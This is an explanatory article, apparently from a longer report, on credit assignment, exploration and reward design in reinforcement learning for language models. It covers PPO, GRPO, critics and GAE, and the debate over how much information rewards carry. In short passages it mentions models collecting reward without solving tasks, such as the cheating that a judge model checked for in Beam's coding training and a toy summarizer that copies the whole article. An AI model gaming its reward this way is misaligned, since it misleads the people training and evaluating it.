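# Credit assignment, exploration and reward design in reinforcement learning for language models

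## What reinforcement learning is and where its three difficulties come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, a program or a person scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. In supervised learning, every training example includes the right answer, but a reinforcement learner gets only a number for how well its attempt went, without an example of a better one.

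For decades researchers used reinforcement learning mainly on board games, robots and video games. Since about 2022 it has also been a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It is first trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, and reinforcement learning comes later. The usual reason for adding it, given by Microsoft AI (2026) in its report on the model MAI-Thinking-1, is that the earlier stages supply broad knowledge but leave open how the model should behave, how it should work through long tasks and how much computation it should spend on an answer.

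Learning from scores poses three difficulties. The learner has to find out which of its actions produced the score (credit assignment). It has to try actions whose value it does not know (exploration). And somebody has to define a score that measures what they want (reward design).

### A maze with two junctions

A simulated mouse in a small maze turns left or right at a first junction, then left or right at a second. It finds food only if it goes left and then right. The mouse's position is the state, and each turn is an action. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Before training, the mouse turns either way with probability one half. A complete run is a trajectory, also called an attempt or a rollout. The reward is the number that training assigns to the run, here 1 for food and 0 for a dead end.

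The value of a state is the reward to expect from there onward if the current policy continues. At the entrance it is 1/4, because one route in four leads to food. After a left turn it is 1/2, and after a right turn it is 0. The advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average from the same point:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking action a in that state. Turning left at the entrance has an advantage of 1/2 − 1/4 = +1/4, and turning right has −1/4. The advantages depend on the policy as well as the maze. Once the mouse reliably turns right at the second junction, turning left at the entrance leads to food every time, and its advantage rises to +1/2.

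When rewards arrive at several points, the learner adds them up, often with a discount that makes later ones count for less. The maze gives a single reward at the end, as do most tasks used to train language models.

### The policy gradient

A mouse with so few choices could keep its policy in a short table. A language model's policy is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and training has to move all of them in a direction that raises the expected reward. Write p(τ) for the probability that the policy produces trajectory τ, and R(τ) for that trajectory's reward. The expected reward is

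J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

summed over all trajectories. Only p depends on θ. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p,

∇J = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log p(τ) ]

The right-hand side is an average over trajectories that the policy itself produces. One can therefore estimate it by running the policy and averaging, without knowing how the maze works inside. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The environment's part does not depend on θ, so it drops out:

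∇J = E[ Σₜ R(τ) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on training language models, splits each term into two factors: a direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, and a number for how good the action was. A positive number pushes the action's probability up and a negative one pushes it down.

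In this form the estimate is very noisy. If one answer earns 100 and another 101, the update pushes hard towards both, and the small difference that matters emerges only after many samples. The cure is to subtract a baseline b, a reference score, from the reward. This leaves the average update unchanged, because in any state

E[ b ∇log π(a | s) ] = b Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = b Σ ∇π(a | s) = b ∇1 = 0

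The probabilities of all actions sum to one for any parameter values, so the extra pushes cancel. This requires b to be independent of the action taken, but b may vary with the state. The value of the state is a natural choice because reward minus value estimates the advantage. With a baseline of 100.5, the two answers above get +0.5 and −0.5.

### From the maze to text

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes the state for a single response as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action as the next token, and the reward as arriving at the end. When a model searches the web or runs code, treating a whole turn as one action is often more convenient. The state then includes files, web pages and other things the model sees only in part, and the next state depends on what the tool returns.

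A language model's trajectories are far longer than the mouse's two turns. Zhang puts a solution to a grade-school math problem at around 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, averaged about 23,000 tokens on a hard competition. Attempts that use tools take 10 to 100 turns or more and routinely exceed 100,000 tokens.

Language models have a very large action space. Beam, an open model that the company Reflection released in October 2026, chooses each token from a vocabulary of 151,936 (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), so there are about 10^2591 possible responses of 500 tokens. A policy that started from random choices, as the mouse did, would almost never write a correct proof.

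But a language model starts reinforcement learning with some skill. It already solves many problems with some probability, called its pass rate, and it gives most of the vocabulary almost no probability at each step. In the report on Beam, the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model sampled was 0.37 nats early in reinforcement learning and 0.50 at the end, which is about as much uncertainty as an even choice among 1.4 to 1.6 tokens. This narrow range of choices makes training feasible, but it also means that the model will hardly ever sample, and so be rewarded for, an approach to which it gives almost no probability.

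Two more unusual features of language models make training easier. Within one response, the transitions are known exactly, since the next state is the old text with one token added. The trainer can also restart the model from any prefix, which few robots allow. If the model finishes a half-written solution twenty times, the share of correct endings estimates the value of that halfway point. Zhang cautions that feeding the text back in does not exactly restore the original computation, which can add noise to the estimate, and that when the model uses tools, restoring the text does not restore the files or web pages it has changed.

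### PPO, GRPO and a group of eight attempts

In practice trainers rarely use the bare policy gradient. Attempts come from the policy as it stood before an update, and they fit the new policy less well with each step. Beam's training ran generation and updating side by side, and the tokens in an update were on average five policy versions old. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a method from 2017, limits how far an update can go on such data. For each token it takes the ratio ρ of the new probability to the old one and maximises

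min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" holds the ratio between the two bounds. Suppose ε is 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the token is 20% likelier than it was, so the update gains nothing by going further. For a token with a negative advantage, the same happens at 20% less likely.

PPO estimates advantages using a critic, a separate network trained to predict value. The critic requires a lot of extra memory and compute. Lambert counts it as the fourth model in the system, after the policy, the model that scores responses and a frozen reference copy, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that it is typically as large as the policy.

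Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, does without the critic. The policy makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Every token of attempt i gets the same Aᵢ, and the method keeps PPO's clipping. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 attempts per question. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

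Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviations from the mean are 0.5625 for each success and 0.0625 for each failure. They average 0.1875, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, about 0.433. Dividing each attempt's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation gives eight advantages that sum to zero: 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, for each success and −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58, for each failure.

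*OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of these methods, points out that the details depend on convention. Many statistics packages divide by seven instead of eight when they compute the standard deviation, which gives 0.463 and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. The formula also differs from the pure baseline in the derivation above in two ways. First, the group mean includes the attempt's own reward, which shrinks the average update by one eighth but doesn't change its direction. Second, dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect because it changes how much each prompt counts. A lone success among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65, while each of four successes gets +1.

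If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. At a pass rate of 25%, this happens in about one group in ten. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which trained models with GRPO, handled this by keeping a buffer of attempts with nonzero advantages and updating the model only once the buffer was full.

Many systems add one more term, the KL penalty. It is a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, and its purpose is to stop the policy from drifting too far in pursuit of reward. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. PPO systems usually subtract the penalty from the reward, whereas Shao and colleagues put it directly into the training objective. With x as the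 reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, they charge

x − log x − 1

times a coefficient of 0.04. The expression is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, then x is 0.5 and the charge is 0.19 before the coefficient and less than 0.01 after it. A penalty that small tolerates a good deal of movement where the advantages are of the order of 1.

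### The three difficulties, one at a time

Credit assignment is the problem of estimating, from attempts already made and scored, what each action contributed. Marvin Minsky named it in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). A game of checkers ends in a win or a loss after many decisions, and the result alone does not show which of them deserve the credit. Richard Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, focused on rewards that come long after the action. Zhang defines an action's credit precisely enough to test, as the expected difference in final reward between taking that action and taking an alternative, from the same state and with the same policy afterwards. If the alternative is a fresh draw from the policy, this difference equals the advantage.

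Suppose a model adds a column of thirty numbers, writing out each partial sum, and gets the total right half the time. Exploration is easy here because the model often succeeds, and reward design is easy because the total can be checked exactly and a correct total is all that anyone wants. Credit assignment is still difficult because, when the total is wrong, the score doesn't show which of the thirty additions contained the error.

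Suppose four of eight mice in the maze turn left at the entrance, and two of those four find the food. The other two turn left again, and GRPO gives them −0.58 for each turn, although the first was correct. This error averages out over the group, because the four left turns at the entrance get +0.58 on average and the four right turns get −0.58. In this example, a single score for the whole attempt therefore favors the correct first turn on average, but it is noisy, and the noise grows with the number of actions that share the score.

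Exploration concerns which actions the learner tries. Rewards give the learner information only about the actions it took, so it must divide its attempts between the best action it knows (exploitation) and actions that might prove better. The classic example is the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and wants to lose as little as possible compared with playing the best machine throughout. Herbert Robbins gave the problem its modern form in 1952. According to the statistician Peter Whittle, Allied scientists had already worked on it without success during the Second World War.

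Each pull pays immediately, so it is clear which pull deserves the credit, and the reward is coins, which are what the gambler wants. The gambler can still choose badly. Suppose one machine pays half the time and another pays 80% of the time, but the first pull on the better machine pays nothing. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far may never try the better one again.

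The people who set up the training design the reward. They need a reward that can be computed, called the proxy reward, and a policy that earns a lot of it should also do well on the quality they care about. The best-known early warning came from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. Suppose a program picks one of three ready-made summaries of an article, and its reward is the share of the article's words that the summary contains. After trying all three many times, the program learns their scores perfectly and settles on the summary that copies out the article.

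If the learner knew the true advantage of every action it took, it would have no credit assignment problem, but it would still know nothing about the actions it never tried. If it had a record of every possible attempt and its reward, it would not need to explore. Neither kind of information would help the summary program, because it has made no mistake about its reward and the flaw is in the reward itself.

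Cases in actual training are seldom this clear-cut. Reflection wanted Beam to solve tasks in few tokens, so it penalized length. Ioannis Antonoglou, the company's chief technology officer, told Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that a model trained with a naive penalty "will just learn to not solve the task". As an invented example, suppose a correct answer earns 1, every thousand tokens subtract 0.05, and a serious attempt takes 5,000 tokens. At a pass rate of 20%, a serious attempt earns 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 on average, so the model does better by giving up at once for roughly zero. At 60%, a serious attempt earns +0.35 on average, which is better than giving up. Whether this reward is well designed therefore depends on how often the policy already succeeds, which depends partly on exploration. Antonoglou's remedy was a very large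 amount of reinforcement learning, which he said eventually produces a model that is both successful and concise.

### Where rewards come from and how large the training has grown

Language models get their rewards from three main sources. The oldest in wide use is human preference: people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model trained on the comparisons scores new ones. InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in March 2022, combined such a model with PPO. The second is a verifier, a program or model that judges whether a result is correct, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one or running tests on code. DeepSeek-R1 made this approach famous. The third is a rubric reward, where a model checks a response against written criteria. A single run can mix these sources. In Beam's training on software tasks, code first had to pass its tests. A judge model with a rubric then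 looked for signs of cheating, and the correctness score went to zero if it found any.

The amount of computation has changed quickly. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) compares the two stages for three models in GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip).

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
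| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 170% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 400% (estimate) |

The chips differ from row to row, so only the ratios can be compared, and even those overstate the shift. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than pretraining does, so its share of the calculations is smaller than its share of the hours. Still, the direction of the shift is hardly in doubt. Lambert also reproduces figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis for the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI, though the later figures are estimates. In these figures, pretraining falls from 67% of the total at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training (all training after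 the base model) rise from 5% to 55%.

Beam's run produced more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, or about four minutes of one chip's time per attempt. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, and about 2% took over an hour. Given numbers like these, Lambert calls reinforcement learning at the frontier "mostly an engineering, stability, and throughput problem", in which the learning signal comes mainly from data preparation.

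That is a fair description of where the labour goes, but a good part of the data preparation deals with the old difficulties. Reflection gathered several million tasks and kept nearly one million. It looked for tasks on which the current policy could find both successes and failures, rather than ones where all or most of a group of attempts would score zero, or all or most would earn full marks. It also removed tasks whose reward a model could collect without solving them, and removed more as new ways to do this turned up during training.

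## How much information one reward carries

Reflection kept the tasks on which Beam sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. One reason to choose such tasks is that their rewards carry more information than rewards that are always the same. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt. Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning gets far less information than pretraining, and that this limits what it can achieve.

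### The argument and its premises

The best-known version of this argument, from the philosopher Toby Ord's October 2025 essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), rests on four premises.

1. A pass-or-fail reward tells the learner at most one bit.
2. The learner has to write a whole attempt to get that bit. Ord takes more than 10,000 tokens as typical for early reasoning models, and guesses 1 million for agent tasks that take a person about an hour and a half.
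3. Next-token training gives a signal at every token. Picking one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces that to about 11, and a model that has learned to use the context still gets about 3.
4. A token costs roughly the same computation in both kinds of training.

Reinforcement learning provides at most 0.0001 bits of information per token on reasoning problems and 0.000001 on agent tasks, compared with 3 in pretraining. Ord estimates that an hour of reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than an hour of pretraining.

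Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint the same month in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said the method amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". He also objected that it gives credit to the wrong turns in a successful attempt, but that is a credit assignment problem, which a reward of many bits might not solve.

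### What the pass rate does to the count

One bit is the best case. Patel worked out the rest in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, using an answer that is one token long and to which the model gives probability p. If the trainer shows the model the correct answer, the model gains −log₂ p bits. If the trainer only marks the model's guess right or wrong, the average gain is the binary entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

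At a pass rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits of information, but only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Each failure carries only 0.014 bits because failure is expected, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

| Pass rate | Correct answer shown | Guess marked right or wrong | Attempts needed to match one shown answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits | 7 |
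| 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits | 82 |
| 0.001 | 10 bits | 0.011 bits | about 870 |

The right answer is at least as informative as the mark, because anyone who knows the answer can also mark the guess. Yet when the probability of a correct guess is above one half, the mark seems to carry more information. At 0.9, the formulas give 0.47 bits for the mark and only 0.15 for the answer. This happens because the formula for the answer counts only the surprise at the answer that turned out to be right, whereas the formula for the mark averages over both outcomes.

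A learner that guesses at random among 100,000 tokens starts with a pass rate of 0.00001 and has to multiply it by ten five times to reach 1. An attempt carries more than half a bit only during the last of these tenfold increases. On a logarithmic axis, each increase has the same width, and the range where rewards are informative is a narrow strip at the right-hand end. On a linear axis from 0 to 1, pass rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the width, and the two methods look evenly matched.

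In his essay, Patel justifies this logarithmic axis by scaling laws, the regular relations between computation and performance, which he takes to mean that every tenfold improvement requires the same amount of computation. Under a power law, however, each tenfold improvement requires the same multiple of the computation already used, so later improvements require more. The axis shows how far a learner has to improve, but its width is a poor guide to the total computation required.

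### Choosing problems near one half

By this calculation, a reward carries the most information when the current policy solves the problem about half the time. This is a reason to pretrain first, because pretraining raises the pass rate at the start of reinforcement learning, and to make the problems harder as the model improves. Patel adds that it helps explain why self-play has succeeded in games, where an equally strong opponent keeps the chance of winning near 50%.

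The pass rate need not be exactly 50%, because the information from each attempt falls slowly near that peak. A pass rate of 25% still gives 0.81 bits, and one of 12.5% gives 0.54. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) therefore estimates each problem's pass rate from past attempts and gives more attempts to problems with rates closer to 50%.

In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjusted the difficulty of problems by restarting the model partway through an earlier attempt. When one or two attempts out of eight succeeded, they restarted it from a successful attempt, which made the problem easier. When six or seven succeeded, they restarted it from a failed one, which made the problem harder. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a 14-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary method's best level 2.01 times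 as fast, and a 32-billion-parameter model 1.55 times as fast. Some of the time saved came from not having to generate the replayed text. In a separate test on mathematics, training was 1.92 times as fast with both kinds of restart but 1.13 times as fast with only the restarts from successful attempts, so making easy problems harder mattered a good deal. The scores average repeated evaluations of single training runs, so the exact speedups are uncertain.

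### Bits offered and bits learned

All these figures are upper bounds on what a learner could take from each token or attempt, and Ord warns that real training may fall well short of them in either case.

In pretraining the shortfall is large. Ord checks his estimate of 3 bits per token by dividing the size of GPT-4's weights by the number of training tokens, which also gives about 3, but this counts some 30 bits for each parameter. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained a small model on random token sequences, which it could only predict by storing them, and found that it held just under 4 bits per parameter. Patel calculated that Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, has 0.07 bits of weights per token, but he counted 16 bits per parameter. At 4 bits per parameter, the figure is about 0.02. If large models store information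 at the rate Tan and colleagues measured, pretraining keeps less than a hundredth of the 3 bits available per token. Even so, 0.02 bits is 200 times the per-token ceiling for a 10,000-token attempt, so this objection narrows the gap between pretraining and reinforcement learning but doesn't close it.

Other critics reject the premise that a reward carries only one bit. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, rewarded a coding model with the fraction of required checks that its program passed, or zero if the program broke anything that had worked before. With twelve checks, there are 13 possible scores, so the reward carries at most 3.7 bits. Partial credit also lets the model learn from more groups of attempts. At a pass rate of 5%, all the attempts would fail in about two thirds of groups of eight, and a pass-or-fail reward would provide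 no learning signal from those groups.

Ord allows for such rewards but doubts that a model can extract more than a few useful bits from a score. One comparison in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) supports his doubt, since models trained with a detailed reward did about as well as models trained with a sparse one. Rewards for intermediate steps could provide more information, but they also create problems.

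### Fewer bits, but about the right thing

Another reply is that the count is correct, but the argument wrongly assumes, without saying so, that all bits are equally valuable. Most of the bits in a page of text concern details, such as wording and names, that don't affect whether a task succeeds. Next-token training has to fit all of these along with whatever would help with the task. A reward bit is entirely about success, or at least about whatever the reward measures.

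In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) explain how reinforcement learning could separate useful features of a solution from irrelevant ones. Training a model to copy a worked solution gives it no information about which features mattered, so it has to treat the method and the wording alike. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many solutions and receives a score for each. Useful features are repeatedly associated with high scores, while the updates from irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

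The speed of such training is the main evidence for this reply. Mehta and colleagues ran 108 rounds of 128 attempts on a model with a trillion parameters. Even at 3.7 bits each, those 13,824 attempts could have delivered only about 6 kilobytes of information, yet the model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark that tests adding features to existing software, rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 60 rounds and raised its score on the MATH500 benchmark from 71.6% to 79.8%.

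Gains this fast are possible even if each attempt delivers only a few bits, because a model that starts close to the goal needs little information to reach it. Suppose a model can already carry out a thousand strategies, one of which works well. Picking that one takes about ten bits, however much text it would take to describe the strategy. Learning English from nothing would take far more, and no one teaches it to a model by reward. How far reinforcement learning goes beyond picking among existing abilities is a separate dispute.

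### How small a change is enough

If rewards carry little information, a small change to the model should be able to hold all of it. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition, called an adapter. Each weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, r, is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 1 trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

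Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) predicted from the number of bits in the rewards that adapters of very low rank would be enough for reinforcement learning. In its mathematics experiments, rank-1 adapters performed as well as training all the weights. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so its rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters. In supervised training, low-rank adapters fell behind full training once the data exceeded their capacity.

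The article also proves the bound. A policy-gradient update is the product of a direction and an advantage. The direction depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so all the update's information about the reward function comes from the advantage. An advantage with B possible values carries at most log₂ B bits, however large the model is. The proof covers only policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also learned to predict what its tools would return could gain much more information from the same attempt.

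Three million parameters can store far more than 320,000 bits, so the rank-1 result is a weak test. Morris and colleagues ran a stricter one by training only 13 parameters of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in all, in a 7-billion-parameter model. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all the weights were trained. The run scored about 205,000 attempts, and a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit. Two thirds of the gain from full training therefore fitted into about a thousandth of the bits the rewards could have carried. Supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached 83% on grade-school problems, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning. The size of either gain is unclear, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The model also belongs to the Qwen family, which may have been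 pretrained on similar problems and so had less to learn.

Reinforcement learning may have trouble finding a change to a model even when that change is small. Bridgewater's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) compressed the effect of reinforcement learning into a few kilobytes and proved that the result would beat the original model by 9 to 51% on new problems of the same kind. The researchers first trained a large model without a size limit, then trained a small adapter to imitate it. Training the small adapter directly by reward lowered the guaranteed score by about 15% on average. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) also found that some small models earned more reward with adapters of rank 256 than with lower-rank ones, but its 24-hour runs were too short to show whether the lower-rank adapters were full or just learning slowly.

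The most direct measurement comes from Tan and colleagues, who hid secret two-digit codes, each holding 6.6 bits, in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model to copy example answers, stored 92% of the codes' bits. GRPO, in which the model had to guess the codes, stored none. For codes that appeared 64 times in the data, the model made 1,536 guesses at each and was right between zero and ten times. One correct guess is enough to identify a code completely, but even the code guessed correctly ten times took only 0.48 fewer bits to encode after training, far less than the 6.6 bits the model could have learned.

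On three-digit addition, where the model already got 77% right, it did store some information about its training examples under GRPO, roughly a third as much as under supervised training at the same accuracy. When the model writes a correct answer itself, the reward only has to confirm it, so the one-bit limit applies to what the model doesn't already produce. The experiment used a half-billion-parameter model and two artificial tasks, but the results on the secrets show why reward is a poor way to teach arbitrary facts.

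### Are the gains narrow?

Ord reconciled his count with the success of reasoning models by predicting that reinforcement learning would produce great depth in the skills it trained but little breadth beyond them. As a result, new models would have fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with pretraining.

Some later results fit the prediction that reinforcement learning produces narrow gains. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu et al., 2026) found large gains on tasks similar to the training data, but they carried over inconsistently and could vanish where a task required a different pattern of reasoning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) supports the prediction but undermines the explanation that rewards carry too few bits. It evaluated more than 20 models, and most of those that excelled at mathematics had improved little elsewhere. But when one base model was trained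 on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning carried over to other tasks better than supervised training, which often damaged general abilities. Supervised training offers far more bits per token, so it should have carried over better if a shortage of bits caused narrow gains.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics also helped with programming. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, it raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 58.5% to 82.9%, as much as training on chat did. On AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended conversation by having a judge model compare replies, training on mathematics raised the win rate from 4.3% to only 29.9%, while training on chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 61.2%. The base model had not been trained as an assistant, so large gains were easy to make.

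Surge AI, which sells training data, reports transfer in larger models. Mehta and colleagues found gains on all six outside benchmarks they tried, but all six involved coding or command-line work. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on 363 office tasks gained 5.8 points on a software benchmark. Those two kinds of work are less alike, but a companion paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), describes a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning, so the gain may not have come from the rewards.

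The prediction is wrong if it means that gains stay within the trained subject. There is good evidence for a weaker version, that gains shrink as tasks become less similar to the training tasks. None of these experiments tests Ord's broader forecast about unplanned abilities in the largest models, which are trained on many subjects at once.

### What longer tasks do to the count

A fixed handicap, even a factor of 10,000, would delay progress by shifting the curve of performance against the logarithm of computation to the right, but it would not change the curve's slope. The handicap grows with task length, which is a more serious problem.

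Lengthening attempts from 10,000 tokens to a million divides the reward's bits per token by a hundred. Trainers can recover some of this loss. Raising the pass rate from 1% to 50% increases the information in a pass-or-fail reward from 0.08 bits to 1, and using twelve separate checks could increase it to 3.7. Together these changes multiply the bits by about 46, so a trainer who made both would still get fewer bits per token than with the shorter attempts.

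## One score for a whole response

Longer attempts also make the reward harder to use. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whether or not that token decided the outcome. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter attempts. It works because its errors cancel over many attempts, but the longer the attempts are, the more of them this takes.

### Right on average, noisy in each attempt

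Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. With a baseline of 0.5, a correct attempt scores +0.5 and a failed one −0.5. A choice that makes no difference, such as opening with "First" or "Let's", appears equally often in correct and failed attempts, so the increases and decreases in its probability cancel. A choice that helps appears more often in correct attempts, so its probability rises overall, as it did for the correct first turn in the maze.

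The general argument follows from the definition of the advantage. After token a in state s, the expected reward is Q(s, a), so with a baseline b the expected score is

Q(s, a) − b = A(s, a) + (V(s) − b)

The term in brackets does not depend on the token, so it cancels on average, as any baseline does, and only the advantage remains. Given enough attempts, a single score therefore moves the model in the same direction as an exact score for each token would.

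In any one attempt, though, a token's score also contains the effects of all the other tokens. Within a single response, the reward minus the value at the start is the sum of the advantages along the way:

R − V(s₁) = A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T

Suppose again that the pass rate is one half, and that a hundred choices matter equally. The reward has a variance of 0.25, and each choice accounts for a hundredth of it, so a typical advantage is √0.0025 = 0.05. But each choice receives a score of +0.5 or −0.5, which is ten times as large. Averaging over n attempts shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so it takes about 100 attempts for the noise to shrink to the size of the signal from one choice. With 10,000 equally important choices, a typical advantage is 0.005, and this takes about 10,000 attempts.

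The same ratio holds for the update as a whole. If all choices have gradients of similar size, an update from a single score has about T times the variance of an update from exact advantages, where T is the number of choices. T is usually well below the number of tokens, because a token that was almost certain has a gradient near zero. Similar choices also recur across problems, so training averages over more than the attempts at one problem.

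Agent tasks are still long enough for a single score to cause trouble. Zhang cites a setup in which attempts to fix software bugs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an attempt fails because of one wrong command on turn 3, dozens of sound commands after it get the same penalty.

### A wrong answer with a good first step

In an invented example, a model writes a four-step solution, starting with a 50% chance of success. It first sets up the right equation, which raises the chance to 60%. Then it makes a sign error, and the chance drops to 10% because the model only occasionally catches such errors later. It simplifies the wrong equation correctly, which leaves the chance at 10%, and then writes down a wrong answer.

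| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Step's own credit | Single score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sets up the equation | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Makes a sign error | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Simplifies | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Writes the answer | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The credits add up to −0.5, the score of the whole attempt. With a single score, all four steps get −0.5, including the good first one.

Other attempts correct this. Of those that begin with the same first step, 60% succeed and score +0.5, while 40% fail and score −0.5, so the step averages +0.1, which equals its credit. Only 10% of attempts succeed after the sign error, so it averages −0.4, although its credit is −0.5. The simplification also averages −0.4, although its credit is 0. But any other third step that left the chance of success at 10% would average −0.4 too. The probabilities of the possible third steps must sum to one,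 so they can't all fall, and the equal downward pushes on them cancel.

### How a critic would divide the score

A critic estimates the value at every token, so it can supply a separate credit for each step of a single attempt. The basic quantity is the temporal-difference error, the change in estimated value from one state to the next plus any reward that arrives in between:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

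The discount γ is usually 1 for language models. If the critic's estimates are exact, the four errors in the example are +0.1, −0.5, 0 and −0.1, the same as the step credits.

Critics are never exact, so PPO usually combines each error with the ones after it, a method called generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count. At λ = 0, each step gets only its own error. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final reward minus the value at the start of the step.

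| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sets up the equation | +0.10 | −0.16 | −0.50 |
| Makes a sign error | −0.50 | −0.53 | −0.60 |
| Simplifies | 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Writes the answer | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With an exact critic, λ = 0 is best. Now suppose the critic's estimate of the chance of success wrongly stays at 60% after the sign error. At λ = 0, the sign error gets a credit of 0 and the harmless simplification gets −0.5. At λ = 1, both get −0.6. Any other failed continuation from the point just before the simplification would also get −0.6, and the critic's mistake there cancels on average because it does not depend on the step the model chose. A high λ therefore uses the critic mainly as a baseline and leaves most of the noise in place. A low λ removes noise, but the critic's mistakes then cause credit to go to the wrong steps.

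Choosing λ is harder for long responses. At λ = 0.95, a common setting in older work, an error 90 tokens later gets a weight below 1%. In a response of 10,000 tokens, the final reward would have almost no effect on the early tokens except through the critic's estimates.

### How accurate PPO's critics were

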